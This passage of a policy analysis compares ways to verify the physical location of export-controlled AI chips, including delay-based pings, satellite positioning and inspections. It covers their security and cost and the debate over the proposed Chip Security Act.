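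IAPS concluded that these methods are probably secure enough for operators who are very worried about getting caught, but not for those with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat. The experiments show that cheating is cheap, but they don't measure how much the fear of getting caught deters operators, so IAPS had to use judgement in separating the two groups.

IAPS judged that delay-based methods would discourage most adversaries from trying to fake a chip's location. It did not expect the methods to stop everyone, because an operator could use a fast private link to make a chip seem closer than it is.

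IAPS also considered two responses to a failed check. The chip could stop working, or lose some of its capabilities, until someone verified its location, much as many printers reject cartridges from another region. Alternatively, investigators could use suspicious results to decide where to look, which is safer because a false alarm would not shut down an honest customer's computers.

A December 2024 report from CNAS proposed a reward for chipmakers instead. The Commerce Department would define a set of hardware security features, and new export restrictions would not apply to chips that had them.

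In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still saw a role for satellite positioning, provided that the satellites authenticate their signals. Such positioning is reasonable as an additional check but cannot replace a timed reply, because authenticated signals can still be relayed.

The agreement among these early reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aarne co-wrote both the first CNAS report and the IAPS report. Aarne later worked on the design for a sealed chip enclosure.

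### Comparisons from 2026

Satellite positioning suits laptops, tablets and phones, but AI chips need latency-based checks, according to *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a February 2026 paper by the American Security Fund and the location-checking company GeoComply.

GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* is a sales page for a service that detects chip smuggling, and it invites exporters to book a demonstration. It predicts that location verification would probably be the main technique under the Chip Security Act, which would create demand for that service. Its doubts about satellite positioning are easier to accept because independent experiments on spoofing and indoor reception support them.

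Some people in the chip industry still treat satellite positioning as a serious option. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes GPS built into a chip, timed messages and geofencing (limiting what a chip can do outside a set area) as relatively mature. GPS is mature, but it is mostly used by people who want to know their own location and have little reason to falsify it.

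In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald compared delay-based checks with two kinds of inspection. They consider site visits effective but so laborious and expensive that they would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less but are easier to stage, and an operator could now use AI to generate the footage. Delay-based checks provide nearly real-time information. These are judgements, although the replica servers in the Super Micro case support the concern about staging.

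Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion expensive enough, even if not impossible. Satellite positioning does badly by this lower standard too, because it is so cheap to spoof.

### CSET's four criteria

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares methods more systematically. It reviews five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. It divides geolocation into satellite positioning, network-based methods and delay-based methods, which it calls "ping-based location verification". Feldgoise described the results to Tavenner in October 2026.

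An effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In CSET's assessment, only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fail on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy.

CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria. This would allow a better satellite receiver in future, if its maker could show that it was secure against the operator.

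Spoofing experiments support CSET's low security rating for satellite and network-based methods. Its passing rating for physical inspections depends more on judgement, because smugglers have reportedly deceived inspectors. In written testimony to the House science committee in 2025, Allen cited an investigation by the news site The Information. It reported that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already smuggled to China and attached them to other servers.

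An inspection is therefore secure only if the inspectors do it well. Rehman objects that the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged staging in the Super Micro case shows the concern is realistic.

The security of ping-based verification depends on which part of the chip's system signs the reply. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) summarises the three options CSET considered.

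| What signs the reply | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Cheapest and least secure |
| Firmware, the low-level software that runs a device | A compromise between the other two, and CSET's recommendation |
| Dedicated hardware | Most secure, but no help with chips already in use |

CSET's preferred version is therefore not the most secure one. It also depends on the TEE, so it could not cover the export-controlled chips that lack one.

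### Estimates of cost

CSET also compared the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that met its criteria, physical inspections and ping-based verification. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. One likely reason is that each inspection requires another visit, whereas the same landmarks can check any number of chips within range.

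This result shows that the ranking holds across a wide range of assumptions. But it comes from a simulation, and ping-based checks are too new to export control for anyone to know how often real smugglers would defeat them. The method that detects the most chips per dollar can still miss a large share of them, for example because they are switched off. Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based verification has serious limitations, and recommended physical inspections to supplement it, especially to follow up on suspicious results. The expense of evading the checks could deter some smugglers, but Feldgoise considers it impossible to know how many.

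IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Whether that is enough depends on the number of landmarks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill of that name, describes a system with a dozen or more landmarks. The R Street Institute reports that CSET's range is 39 to 500.

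IAPS's figure of $1 million would provide about $25,600 per landmark for a network of 39, but only $2,000 per landmark for a network of 500, or about $56 a month over three years. That might rent a small server, but it would hardly pay for a machine in a guarded building with a verified location. The figure therefore fits a small network better than a large one. Even a true cost of $10 million would be only 2 per cent of the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the Super Micro case.

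### Objections from industry and critics

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the Act's chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The association is right that the approach is new to export control. It is only partly right to call the approach "untested", because prototypes work, but apparently no one has publicly tested them against an operator trying to cheat.

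"Potentially infeasible" is the weakest of the three descriptions. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill and got nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America. But Nvidia has also built its own location software, which is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection. The House committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law.

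Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute accepts that a tracking network is feasible but argues that it could make AI chips less secure. In his view, a new network connection to the TEE would give attackers a way in and defeat the TEE's purpose. Attackers could also target the landmarks by flooding them with traffic or interfering with message times.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Act, rejects the related charge that ping-based verification would create a backdoor. It says the software would be transparent, the chip's owner would control it, and it would use authenticated channels that Nvidia already uses to manage fleets of chips. This answers fears of secret access well, but it only partly answers Dalton, because openly published code can also contain mistakes that attackers exploit. The risk would be smaller if the new code only signed a random number.

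Owner control also has a drawback for the verifier. A scheme can let the owner decide whether to answer, but the signing must happen somewhere the owner cannot alter.

Dalton also objects, correctly, that a country could keep smuggled chips where the location estimate is ambiguous. Johor Bahru, just across the strait from Singapore, is one such place. The Center for AI Safety gives the method's precision as about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Alpay and Alpay's uneven results suggest that this precision is realistic only where the chip is close to a landmark and has a direct connection to it.

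In March 2026, DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* reported an objection about customers' trust from ITI, a technology trade group. ITI accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression of growing US control over the technology and push foreign customers towards other suppliers.

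Supporters reply that the government would learn very little. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would only have to detect and report possible diversions, and that a delay-based check can confirm a location without sending any other data. The Center for AI Safety adds that the Act prohibits kill switches and geofencing, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring such features, so a chipmaker could still add them. Neither side offers measurements of how foreign buyers would react, so both rely on prediction.

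Tech Policy Press published two further doubts. One is that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, partly because it would require vast infrastructure. CSET's estimate of at most 500 servers makes the infrastructure claim hard to defend. The other is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. This fits a case reported in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, in which Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. The alleged deception concerned the customer's identity, which no location check can establish.

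A July 2025 draft of the Act, published by the House Rules Committee, treats location and use as separate matters. It would require licence holders to report credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to spoof its location check. A timed reply can provide evidence of a wrong location, but a company would still have to investigate its customers to find out about a change of user.

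### Adoption so far

The Chip Security Act would leave the choice of method to the Commerce Department. It had not become law by 3 December 2026, when Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Nvidia's own latency-based software is an optional update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), so a smuggler could decline to install it.
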